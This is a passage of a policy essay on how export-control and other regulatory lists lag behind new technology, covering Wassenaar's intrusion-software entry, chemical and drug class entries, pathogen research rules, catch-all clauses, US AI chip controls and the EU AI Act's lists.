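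Defenders use much of the same information. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes a short piece of code that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real. Such code can meet both parts of the definition, and explaining to a foreign software company how it works could then count as an export of technology. Companies that exchanged details of an ongoing attack across borders had the same problem. The definition did not mention the purpose of the work or the consent of the device's owner, which are what separate a researcher from a spyware seller.

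The Wassenaar lists exempt information in the public domain, which supporters of the entry could cite in its defense. This exemption protected researchers who published a flaw at once, but it did not cover responsible researchers while they reported the flaw privately and waited for the company to fix it before publishing.

The EU added the entry to its list at the end of 2014. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule in May 2015 that would have required licences for every destination except Canada. The Bureau received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The Bureau never adopted the rule, and in 2016 the American government returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text.

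In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the entries for systems and software by substituting "command and control" for the references to operating and communicating with intrusion software. The American controls took effect in March 2022, 99 months after the original plenary. The longest delay in the Bureau's other Wassenaar rules since 2017 was 21 months.

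Slow implementation did some good here. The US government held back the 2013 text until the members had fixed it, so American researchers never had to work under the original version. European researchers did, because the EU had adopted that version on schedule.

### New entries after 2022

Russia belongs to every export-control regime except the Australia Group, and since invading Ukraine in February 2022 it has used the consensus rule to keep new items off their lists. According to SIPRI, Wassenaar has since failed to adopt several major proposals. Brockmann and Héau recount in *The multilateral export control regimes* that Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technologies in 2023, and that a Dutch minister expected it to block planned controls on chipmaking equipment too.

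Despite the blockage, the Wassenaar members agreed that same year on new controls for equipment used to produce certain electronic components, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added three processes for making heavy water to its control list. Russia was not the only obstacle. Wassenaar had been discussing emerging technologies for several years, and Brockmann and Héau also blame the fast pace of technological change.

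Governments that wanted the blocked controls began adopting them nationally. The table lists the measures on quantum computing and chips from the timeline for 2024 in *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| Date in 2024 | Country | Subject of the national controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 11 March | United Kingdom | Quantum computing, semiconductors, additive manufacturing |
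| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing, advanced semiconductors |
| 1 July | Italy | Quantum technologies, semiconductors |
| 6 September | United States | Quantum computing, chipmaking equipment, technology for the newest transistors, additive manufacturing |
| 7 September | Netherlands | Advanced chipmaking equipment |
| 8 September | Japan | Quantum computing, semiconductors, scanning electron microscopes |

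Although Wassenaar could not adopt the controls, SIPRI credits it with giving members a forum to discuss them. A deadlocked regime can still help governments write similar control-list entries.

The American rule of 6 September 2024 also gave other countries a reason to adopt the same controls. It created a licence exception that lets companies export certain items without an individual licence to countries with equivalent controls. The exception initially covered 24 technologies and 11 countries (Japan, Australia and nine in Europe). A country qualifies separately for each technology, so a government that controls quantum computers but not chipmaking equipment gets the exception only for quantum computers.

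This arrangement needs no vote, so no single country can block it. Its weakness is that each government writes and updates its own list. The American Chamber of Commerce in the EU noted that smaller companies struggle with conflicting national rules. Goods also move freely between EU member states, so a company could avoid a control by sending the item to a member state that did not control it and exporting it from there. Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice-president of the European Commission, used this argument in 2024 to call for a single set of EU controls.

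The EU list that the Commission adopted in September 2025 partly achieved that. It came into force on 15 November 2025, according to the law firm Shibolet's newsletter, *Developments in Global Trade Controls*. That was 21 months after France imposed its national controls. SIPRI confirms that controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing, all of which Wassenaar members had discussed, have since become EU controls.

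The EU could do this without Russia's agreement because its list can also include items that member states have committed to control within a regime, even if the regime as a whole has not adopted them. The Brussels Times reported that the September 2026 update likewise combined formal regime decisions with "additional commitments" by member states within Wassenaar. The update added some advanced computing chips, tools for cleaning single wafers, and equipment for inspecting the masks used in extreme-ultraviolet chipmaking.

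The Wassenaar Arrangement still makes small changes, such as the revisions and removals of December 2025. SIPRI's yearbook for 2026 describes the 2025 list changes in all four regimes as incremental. As of 5 December 2026, the Arrangement had apparently published no results from a 2026 plenary.

The United States has also become less active in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In March 2025 its Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contacts with foreign governments. Even if Russia lifted its veto, new entries would need a sponsor, and the United States, which was behind several of the blocked proposals, has been doing less of that work.

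### Procedure, politics and definition

These cases help distinguish three causes of delay that need different remedies. They cannot show how often control lists lag, because each went wrong in some way.

Procedure causes the most predictable delay. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took 22 months from its first renewed meeting to bring controls into force. But Britain had noticed Pakistan's purchases at least 16 years before the controls applied, so an instant procedure would have removed less than an eighth of the delay. Procedure mattered more for the satellite software, because its temporary entry kept getting closer to expiry while the body that could replace it was not meeting. A rule that paused the expiry period when a regime could not meet would have solved that problem, though it would not have guaranteed agreement.

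Political delays can last indefinitely. The nuclear suppliers met again after 13 years because of a war and a change in French policy, not because of a deadline. Governments facing such a delay can act alone and recruit others, as Britain did with inverters in 1978 and a larger group did with quantum computers in 2024. The 2024 effort went faster, probably because the governments had already discussed the technical details. These delays are also partly procedural, because governments have a veto only under the consensus rule.

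A bad definition causes harm once it is adopted, so adopting it faster can make the harm worse. If the United States had put the 2013 intrusion-software text into law within its usual year or so, more researchers would have needed licences for harmless work. The satellite entry was so specific that developers' work could fall outside it without any attempt at evasion. Consultation before adoption would probably have exposed the problem with the intrusion-software text, since security researchers raised it as soon as the Bureau asked them. It would have helped less with the satellite entry, because nobody in January 2020 could have told the Bureau which kind of neural network would be common three years later.

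## Entries that name a family or an effect instead of an item

The American entry on satellite-image software described one way of doing a job, so it didn't cover a tool that did the job another way. Drafters who expect such substitutions can widen an entry without giving up the list. They can define a chemical family by its structure, so that the entry covers every member, including those nobody has made yet. Or they can define an activity by its foreseeable result, whatever materials or techniques people use. Both kinds of entry still set limits in the text, whereas an open clause leaves officials to decide what is dangerous.

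How much harmless activity a wider entry covers depends on how closely the structure or predicted result matches the danger. The match is fairly close for nerve agents, looser for drugs and looser still for research on pathogens.

### Nerve agents

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention mixed single items and families long before the Novichok amendment. It names nine sulfur mustards individually, but its entry for sarin covers a family, with sarin and soman as examples. Under a general note in the OPCW's consolidated text, every possible combination of the side groups in such an entry counts as a listed chemical unless the text exempts it.

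Two of the four entries that states added in 2019 define families of Novichok agents. Each describes a fixed core with side chains that can vary up to a stated length. Another entry names a single compound, and the last covers two groups of carbamates, a different type of nerve agent. The first Novichok family has more than 6,000 members, even counting only those with unbranched side chains. If the states had listed only the Salisbury chemical, a weapons programme could have made an agent outside the entry by lengthening one side chain.

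States may keep small quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals, but the OPCW monitors them down to the milligram, according to Chemistry World. The family entries extend that monitoring to close relatives of the known agents. Without these entries, a relative that wasn't listed by name would escape the monitoring, though the ban on chemical weapons would still cover it.

Little public evidence shows whether this has worked. The related agent used against Alexei Navalny fell outside all four entries. Someone planning a murder would hardly have declared the chemical anyway, so the case is weak evidence about deterrence. But it shows that a family entry covers variation only at the points its drafters left open.

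The entries probably catch very little harmless activity. Schedule 1 is meant for chemicals with few or no peaceful uses, and listing compounds that no company makes burdens nobody, though laboratories that hold samples for medical or defensive research have to account for them. The wording does make checking harder, because suppliers and customs officers often look chemicals up by registry number and the family entries give numbers for only a few examples. A chemist has to work out from the structure whether any other compound is covered.

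### Fentanyl variants

American drug law used to list variants of the opioid fentanyl one by one. A supplier could alter the molecule slightly and sell the new substance until the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) listed it too. Prosecutors could still bring charges under a 1986 law on drug analogues, but they had to prove in each case that the substance was substantially similar to a listed drug, both in structure and in actual or claimed effect.

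In February 2018 the DEA temporarily put the whole class of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I, the most restrictive category. The aim was to keep pace with rapidly changing drugs, according to the Office of Senator Cornyn, a supporter of the measure. Congress extended the order repeatedly, and after almost seven and a half years it made the control permanent through the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), as the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) explains. A substance now belongs to the class if it meets certain structural criteria, unless it is exempt or already has its own listing, according to PolicySoup's *S. 331 (119th) Bill Overview*.

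It is hard to tell how much substitution the class entry prevented. China, then the main source of these substances, put the whole class under control in May 2019, so any later fall in new variants could not be attributed to the American order alone. Suppliers could also go back to fentanyl itself or switch to drugs outside the family. Nitazenes, synthetic opioids with a different chemical structure, began to spread in the United States around 2019. The class entry did not cover them, so in 2020 the DEA had to list one of them, isotonitazene, individually.

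The over-inclusion is easier to see. Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law* points out that some members of the class are weaker than fentanyl, though the act's supporters often described the whole class as more dangerous. Because structure alone now determines whether a variant is covered, a prosecutor does not have to show what it does to the body. A variant that turned out to be inactive, or useful as a medicine, would stay in Schedule I until someone exempted it. Nobody knows how many such variants there are, since chemists have made and tested only a fraction of the class.

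Congress kept the definition broad and tried to reduce the damage by making it easier for researchers to get permission. The act lets some of them begin work on Schedule I substances through a faster procedure based on notifying the authorities. This helps university laboratories but not defendants whose substances were weak.

### Research on dangerous pathogens

The US government's 2012 policy on biological research covered a project only if it involved one of 15 named agents and toxins and one of seven kinds of experiment, according to HHS, the federal health department. A scientist could therefore do any of the seven experiments on an unlisted organism, including any coronavirus, without triggering the policy's review.

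By 2014, officials applying the policy had checked a few hundred projects involving the 15 agents and found that only a handful met the criteria (Medical Xpress, 2014). Dangerous experiments may have been rare, or scientists may have been doing them on other organisms, which a review limited to the 15 agents could not have detected.

After the COVID-19 pandemic, the government broadened its rules, partly because of concern about American-funded work in Wuhan on bat viruses distantly related to the one that caused the pandemic. The 2024 policy subjected more studies to special review but was narrower than an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus and told Zimmer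 and Mueller (2024) that it was much clearer and more specific than the old guidance.

The policy did not take effect as planned on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The office missed that deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order.

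The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has no list of agents. It bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as work that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes and could cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and reviving an extinct one. They closely follow the seven kinds of experiment from 2012, so the government has kept its list of effects and dropped only its list of organisms, though the policy describes this as a move away from lists.

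A list of effects can cover a new danger with very little drafting. A footnote places the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, under the first outcome. The 2012 approach would have required officials to add a new agent to the list.

Two gaps remain. The funding ban does not cover privately funded work, although institutions with federal funding must report it. The policy also allows researchers to design a new agent purely on a computer, unless a foreign person or institution "of concern" takes part, but it applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. The policy is too recent for anyone to know whether it has prevented a dangerous experiment.

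Most of the existing evidence about the effect on harmless work comes from the 2025 order, which used similar categories. NIH suspended projects that might meet the definition. According to a statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious-disease institute had first removed projects they judged harmless, but NIH's leadership told them to submit the full list. Some of the over-inclusion therefore came from the instruction to pause anything doubtful, so a better definition alone would not have prevented it.

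Forty of the suspended projects were still on hold in September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a translation of an article in *Science*. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Some others studied antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 suspended tuberculosis awards, many for basic research to find targets for drugs and vaccines. NIH had flagged 12 of these under the outcome about resistance to treatment. Research on how bacteria become drug-resistant will often meet that description.

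NIH announced in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that the suspensions would continue until it set its own requirements under the new policy. In late November 2026, Harvard Medical School's regulatory updates page, *Immediate*, still advised institutions to watch for that guidance.

Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, pointed out that scientists run experiments because they cannot be sure of the result. But the policy asks them to predict it, and better guidance will not remove that difficulty. Research counts as having the potential for a listed outcome if experts would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and an independent body must then review the project, ideally within 90 days. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose federal funding for up to five years, which gives scientists a reason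 to report too much or choose another subject. Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 rules, thought the new ones could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

### One AI prohibition drafted two ways

Defining a class by structure works for chemicals because related molecules often behave alike. Architecture is not as good a guide to what an AI system does, since systems that share an architecture can do unrelated jobs and systems with different architectures can do the same one, as the satellite-software entry showed. A broad entry for AI will therefore usually have to name an effect.

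Suppose legislators want to ban AI systems designed for impersonating people to obtain money. A narrow version might read, "No one may market an AI system that imitates the voice of an identifiable living person in telephone calls without that person's consent." A broad version might read, "No one may market an AI system that could foreseeably deceive people about who is communicating with them and cause them serious financial loss."

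We can test the wording on two imaginary products. The first is a writing tool that learns a person's style from a few hundred messages and then answers mail in that style. Its provider sells it to busy executives, but a fraudster could load it with stolen messages and impersonate the victim in mail to their parents. The second is a speech aid that uses old recordings to rebuild the voices of people who lost them after a stroke. Some of its users are too ill to give legal consent.

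| Product | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tool | Not covered, because it produces text | Probably covered |
| Speech aid | Covered if the patient cannot consent and uses it for calls | Depends on how easily a fraudster could use it |

The narrow version gets both products wrong. It permits the one that fraudsters could use and bans the other for some of the patients who need it most, even though those patients deceive no one they call. Its advantage is that both providers can tell from the text what is allowed before they start selling.

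The broad version works better for the writing tool. For the speech aid, the result depends on facts outside the software. Fraud is unlikely if clinics supply the product and check whose recordings go into it, but foreseeable if anyone can download it. This distinction is sensible, but as with any standard, the provider may not know in advance where the line is.

The word "could" causes a larger problem, because almost any capable chatbot could help with impersonation. Borrowing the American test of a non-trivial likelihood would not solve this, because a popular AI system may handle 100 million conversations a day, far more than the number of times a laboratory runs a particular experiment. If one conversation in a million involves this kind of fraud, the likelihood in any single conversation is trivial, but the system still contributes to about 100 frauds a day. An effect-based entry for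 AI therefore has to specify whether the likelihood refers to one use or to all uses combined. It also needs some way to exempt providers who take reasonable precautions, as the EU's ban on sexual image generators does with its condition about safeguards.

A drafter could also widen the narrow version by one step, as the Novichok entries widen a single compound. The entry could cover imitation of a person's "voice, face or writing style" in any form of communication, and let a guardian consent for a patient. It would then cover the writing tool when the tool imitates someone without consent, and exclude the speech aid, while giving providers a fairly clear rule. But a fraudster could still have an AI system pose as an invented employee of the victim's bank. That system would be outside the family because it imitates no identifiable living person, just as nitazenes were outside the fentanyl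 class.

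## What catch-all clauses added to the lists

However broadly drafters word a list entry, some method will fall outside it. A catch-all clause covers unlisted items without having to describe them. An exporter needs a licence for such an item if they know or suspect that it will serve a named end use or end user, or if the government says so.

The clause still contains a list, but it lists the purposes that cause concern, which change much more slowly than technology does. The EU control list has more than 1,800 items, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), and regularly needs updating. The main EU catch-all names the same three purposes as it did in 2000.

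### Three triggers

Suppose a European company makes inverters, the motor power supplies that Pakistan bought for its centrifuges in the 1970s. The company's model runs just below the frequency at which the EU control list's entry for inverters begins, so it is unlisted. *La clause « catch-all », un instrument de lutte contre la prolifération* (Poitevin, 2009) describes importers who buy a product slightly below a listed parameter and then try to upgrade it. Suppose a trading firm now orders 600 of the company's inverters for what it calls a textile mill.

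Under Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), the main EU law on dual-use exports, the company's duties depend on what it learns. It needs a licence if the licensing authority tells it that the inverters are or may be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. The authority doesn't have to prove this. According to Poitevin, a state can stop an export on mere suspicion or a tip from an intelligence service, without officially giving a reason.

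Now suppose the authority knows nothing, but the buyer's engineer mentions in an email that the inverters will drive centrifuges for a weapons programme. The company is now aware of the use, so it must notify the authority, but it needs a licence only if the authority then decides to require one.

A company may have grounds for suspicion without being sure, for example if the buyer's address turns out to be a flat and the buyer refuses free installation. EU law leaves this case to each member state. A Czech company would have to apply for a licence and a German one would not, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026). If the company has noticed nothing and nobody has warned it, the clause doesn't apply in either country.

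A catch-all can remove most of the decision and implementation lag, because an official can send a letter without waiting for a plenary or new legislation. It reduces recognition lag much less, because someone still has to notice the buyer.

### How the clause spread

The United States adopted the first catch-all in 1990, as part of its Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. Poitevin attributes the move to Iraq's use of unlisted goods in its nuclear programme, though foreign governments discovered the extent of that programme only after the 1991 war. The EU followed in December 1994, in its first regulation on dual-use exports.

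The United States published lists of countries and organisations that might misuse goods, so an exporter could look up a customer. The EU published no such lists, but its clause covered more purposes. Besides weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them, it came to include military uses in countries under an arms embargo and parts for illegally exported military goods.

Argentina, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Pakistan, Russia and Switzerland also adopted catch-alls. The Australia Group was the first of the regimes to add one to its guidelines, in 2002. The Missile Technology Control Regime did the same in 2003, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004.

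In December 2003, the Wassenaar members agreed on a narrower statement, which covers unlisted dual-use goods only if they are going to a country under an arms embargo and are for a military end use. An exporter needs a licence if its government has said that the goods are or may be for such a use. An exporter that learns of the use independently must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

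Much of this caution probably arises because nearly every country has an army that it may lawfully equip. The 42 members would all want to stop a sale for building a nerve agent, but not every sale for military use. A catch-all requires some agreement about which purposes are bad, and the Wassenaar states had that agreement only for embargoed countries.

### Four EU provisions and a treaty definition

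Four articles of the EU regulation allow controls on unlisted items in different ways. The table also includes the definition of a chemical weapon in Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion.

| Provision | Items | Purposes of concern | What brings it into play |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 4 | Any unlisted dual-use item | Weapons of mass destruction and missiles; military use under an embargo; parts for illegally exported military goods | Notice from the authority, the exporter's awareness or, in some states, suspicion |
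| EU Article 5 | Unlisted cyber-surveillance items | Internal repression; serious violations of human rights and humanitarian law | The same three triggers |
| EU Article 9 | Unlisted dual-use items that a member state selects | Public security, including terrorism; human rights | A national ban or licence requirement, such as a national list |
| EU Article 10 | Items on another member state's published list | As in Article 9 | Notice from the exporter's own authority |
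| Convention, Article II | Toxic chemicals and their ingredients | Every purpose the treaty doesn't permit | Nothing further: the definition always applies |

Article 5 combines a catch-all with a class entry, because it covers only items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" using data from information and telecommunication systems. The preamble generally treats products for billing, marketing or network security as harmless. A general-purpose AI model that a police force uses to sift intercepted messages would probably fall outside Article 5, because it wasn't specially designed for covert surveillance. Article 4 has no such limit on items, but repression isn't among the purposes it covers.

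Articles 9 and 10 let one government use another's list. If the Netherlands puts a machine on its national list and Austria does not, Austria can still require a licence from an Austrian exporter by telling the exporter that the shipment may threaten public security or human rights. This requires no vote, but the Austrian authority has to know about the shipment. The Commission published its latest compilation of national lists in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

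Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The Convention therefore starts with a broad ban, whereas export controls start with a list and add a catch-all for what the list misses. The Convention's Schedules matter only for declarations and inspections, so the ban covered Novichoks before they were listed.

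Chlorine is on none of the Schedules, because water companies and manufacturers use enormous amounts of it. OPCW investigators found that someone had used it as a weapon in Syrian villages in 2014, and the criterion made that use illegal without any amendment. But the criterion gave inspectors no routine way to monitor the chlorine beforehand, and it didn't prevent the attacks.

### What the figures show

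EU member states issued 161 licences for unlisted items in 2024, worth about €263 million, according to country data in the European Commission's *Comprehensive data sets related to export controls of dual-use items* (2026). They issued about 115 times as many ordinary individual export licences that year (18,549), so officials evidently don't use the catch-all clause to control trade in general.

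The Commission's main report gives a much larger figure of €3.2 billion for individual licences for "other/non-listed items". About €2.9 billion of that came from French and Spanish licences under national control measures, which are closer to extra lists than to catch-alls, so the total is easy to misread.

The country data also allow a rough comparison of states with and without the suspicion trigger. Sixteen member states have it, though Belgium has it only in Flanders and Wallonia. The other eleven include Germany, France and the Netherlands.

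| | 16 states with the suspicion trigger | 11 states without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary individual export licences, 2024 | 6,386 | 12,163 |
| Licences for unlisted items, 2024 | 112 | 49 |
| Value of licences for unlisted items | €24 million | €239 million |

The states with the trigger licensed unlisted items more than four times as often, relative to their ordinary licences, as the states without it. We would expect this if the trigger brings more cases to officials. But the Czech Republic and Latvia issued 70 of the 112 licences, and the states are grouped by their national laws as of May 2026, some of which may have changed since 2024. The states without the trigger handled fewer but much larger cases. France's 13 licences alone were worth €137 million.

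Germany issued more individual licences than any other member state but reported none for unlisted items. German officials may still have used the clause, but refused the exports it caught or recorded the licences under another heading.

The larger difficulty is that licences record exports that governments allowed, and judging the clause requires knowing which exports it stopped. Member states reported 487 denials in 2024, worth €0.2 billion, compared with 568 in 2021 (European Commission, 2025). Neither these totals nor the 270 infringements and 144 penalties reported for 2024 separate listed from unlisted items. Cases where a company quietly drops a suspicious customer don't appear in any statistics.

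In 2003 the German company Optronic shipped 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes from Hamburg, supposedly to China, without an export licence. The tubes were suitable for centrifuges but too weak to be covered by the relevant list entry, so German officials had used the catch-all to tell the company that it needed a licence. The officials found out about the shipment and had it unloaded in Egypt before it could reach North Korea, its real destination. A German court later sent the company's head to prison.

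Without the catch-all, Germany would have had a much weaker basis for stopping the tubes or prosecuting anyone. But the official warning did not stop the shipment. That took intelligence about the buyer and a shipping line willing to cooperate. One such case proves that the clause can work but is little evidence of how often it does.

Poitevin calls the catch-all a real success because it fills gaps that lists inevitably leave, but argues this from the clause's design and cites no stopped shipments or figures. Poitevin also warns that a catch-all may be little more than legal cover for the exporting government unless there are regular physical inspections and checks after export that the goods reached the declared recipient.

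### The cyber-surveillance clause

The 2021 clause on surveillance technology should be easier to assess, since the Commission reports on these items separately. Member states received 320 applications to export them in 2024, granting 293 licences and refusing 13. In 2023, they granted 330 and refused 20.

These numbers also include both listed and unlisted items. Of the 320 applications, 233 were for systems that intercept telecommunications, 46 for software that monitors communications and 18 for intrusion software, all types of item that the EU already lists. If those applications involved only listed products, at most 23 could have concerned unlisted ones, and probably fewer, because the EU also lists other surveillance items. So the clause seems to have produced few applications, though its effect on companies that never applied is unknown.

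The Commission did not publish its guidelines for exporters until October 2024, nearly 41 months after the EU adopted the regulation. Only ten member states, counting Belgium, have added the suspicion trigger for these items.

The clause also provides a useful way for a catch-all decision about one customer to lead to a proposed list entry. When one member state requires a licence for an unlisted surveillance item, the others have 30 working days to review the information, or up to 60 in exceptional cases. If all of them agree that essentially identical exports should need a licence, the Commission publishes the item, and member states must consider proposing it to the international regimes. Because publication requires every member state's agreement, a single government can block it, much as in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

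### Knowledge, uneven use and uncertainty

Companies have asked since the clause began what it means to "know" about an end use. Poitevin reports that many were unsure whether their usual identity checks on customers were enough or whether they also had to investigate customers' intentions. Prosecutors, in turn, have to prove what an exporter knew. The rule can also reward ignorance, since a company that asks no questions is less likely to become aware of a dangerous end use.

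American law deals with this by defining knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, which a court can infer if someone deliberately avoided the facts. The EU relies more on the authorities to inform the exporter, which settles what the exporter knew. But this works only for buyers the authorities have already identified, and the reason for involving companies is that they often know their customers better than the state does.

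Uneven application can also put companies that report their suspicions at a disadvantage. If the Czech inverter company reports its suspicions and waits for a licence, a German competitor with the same suspicions may ship first. Staffing also varies. When Poitevin wrote in 2009, Sweden's strategic exports agency had about 20 people, five of them working only on dual-use goods, while the Brussels region had three people for arms and dual-use goods together.

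Information-sharing rules reduce undercutting between member states once one government has acted. A member state that requires a licence for an unlisted item normally has to tell the others. An authority considering a licence must check whether another state has refused an essentially identical transaction. If one has, the authority consults that state, which has ten working days to reply. The authority may still approve the export if it explains why. These rules don't help if the first company never reported the order, or if the second government never required a licence.

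The third complaint is that companies bear the uncertainty. A manufacturer can check its product against a list once, but a catch-all clause requires it to check each sale, and a product that was harmless last year may acquire a military use without the manufacturer hearing of it. Large exporters have staff for this, but a small company that has never dealt with export controls may not know the clause exists and can still be prosecuted for failing to apply for a licence.

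Governments respond with advice and outreach. EU member states held 154 outreach events and carried out 1,353 compliance audits in 2024, according to the European Commission. Officials can call every exporter of sensitive goods in a country that has only a few dozen. This is much harder in a country with as many exporters as Germany, and it would be harder still for AI, because a developer anywhere can build a product on someone else's model in an afternoon.

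In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced an evaluation of the whole regulation, with a public consultation to open in July. Publishing separate figures for licences and refusals under each catch-all would answer many of the questions above with little effort.

### American controls on AI chips and training

The United States has used catch-all powers to control AI hardware, through both letters to individual companies and general guidance. In August 2022 the government told Nvidia, the leading maker of chips for training AI models, that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. The government said it was concerned about military use. The requirement took effect immediately, and AMD received a similar letter about its chips.

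The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published control-list entries for such chips on 7 October 2022, 42 days after Nvidia's letter. The letter's head start was modest partly because BIS added the entries without waiting for Wassenaar. The letter also covered future Nvidia chips that matched the A100 on certain measures of performance. In effect, it was a temporary list entry that applied to one company. Chipmakers that had not received a letter were not restricted in this way until October.

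The government can also use a letter to restrict a product that stays just inside the rules. Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to fall below the limits in the American list. In April 2025 the government told the company that the H20 needed a licence, and Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences. The catch-all let the government close the gap quickly, but no company could have predicted either decision from the published rules.

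The guidance goes further, from chips to what people train on them. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) concerns AI models that will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It warns that a licence may be necessary for three activities:

- exporting advanced chips to a data centre that will train such models for a company with its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo
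- transferring chips already abroad to someone who will do so
- giving support, as an American person or company, that may assist such training

All three depend on "knowledge" of the use. Suppose an American company sells servers to a data centre in a country where it normally needs no licence. The data centre rents them to a Chinese company, which trains a language model. The seller has to work out who rents the servers, whether they train models there and what those models will do.

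The last of these is the hardest. A seller of inverters might find out that the buyer's textile mill doesn't exist. But a general-purpose AI model has no single use for a chip seller to check, and the company training it may not choose its military customers until long after the chips have arrived.

BIS partly makes up for this by making it harder for sellers to claim ignorance. The statement forbids them to "self-blind" and refers them to published warning signs. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the guidance itself gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, also expects sellers to have to check customers more thoroughly, in *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. BIS also warned that it may add foreign companies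 to its list of restricted parties for such training, even if they have broken no rule.

The statement is a catch-all for users and uses, but not for items, because the main chips it covers are already on the American list. It doesn't control a dangerous model trained on ordinary hardware. It has no expiry date, but because it isn't a regulation, BIS can withdraw or rewrite it without the formal procedure required to change a regulation.

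### The AI Act's powers over risky systems

The EU's AI Act has no clause that makes an unlisted use high-risk because of what the provider knows or suspects. The nearest equivalents are Articles 79 and 82, which give powers to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check products on sale.

Article 79 applies to any AI system, listed or not. If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the evaluation finds that a high-risk system complies but still presents a risk, Article 82 lets the authority require measures to remove that risk.

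Together these articles still leave a large gap. Suppose an AI system that sets motor insurance prices, a use Annex III doesn't list, charges disabled drivers more for no good reason. The authority can open an evaluation under Article 79, but it will probably find few duties in the Act that apply to the system, because the detailed requirements cover only high-risk systems. Article 82 doesn't help either, for the same reason. The authority would have to rely on other law, such as the rules against discrimination.

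The result is different for a system that screens job applicants, which Annex III does list. If the system meets every requirement and still rejects disabled applicants unfairly, Article 82 lets the authority step in. Article 82 is therefore a catch-all for unforeseen *risks* of listed uses where the requirements fall short, but it doesn't cover uses missing from the list. It will also apply to few systems before December 2027, when the high-risk requirements take effect.

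The AI Act also has weaker triggers than export control. An exporter who learns of a forbidden end use must notify the authority, whatever the product is. Under the Act, duties to report a known risk fall mainly on providers and users of high-risk systems and, for serious incidents, on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A small company that discovers its unlisted system is harming people has no general duty under the Act to tell anyone.

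Before the EU banned image generators that undress people, an authority could have evaluated such a system under Article 79 and perhaps ordered its provider to label the images as artificial, since the Act has labelling duties for synthetic content. But a labelled image harms the person in it almost as much as an unlabelled one. An export-style catch-all might have let the authority write to the provider and forbid it to supply the system for that purpose. The Act had no such clause, so the EU had to amend the list.

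## The European Union's lists of AI uses and their first revision

The ban on sexual image generators is the first entry the EU has added to either of the AI Act's two lists. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine prohibited practices, up from eight. Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) had to pass a law to add the ban because the Commission has no power over the list of prohibited practices. The Commission has some power over Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, but has apparently never used it, as Annex III still reads as legislators wrote it in 2024.

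### Who can change which list

The rules differ according to the change that someone wants to make.

| Change | Who decides | Condition in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Add or modify a high-risk use in one of the eight existing areas | Commission, by delegated act | Its risk equals or exceeds that of the uses already listed |
| Delete a high-risk use | Commission, by delegated act | It no longer poses a high risk, and overall protection stays the same |
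| Add an area or extend an area's heading | Parliament and Council, by legislation | None |
| Change the prohibited practices | Parliament and Council, by legislation | None |

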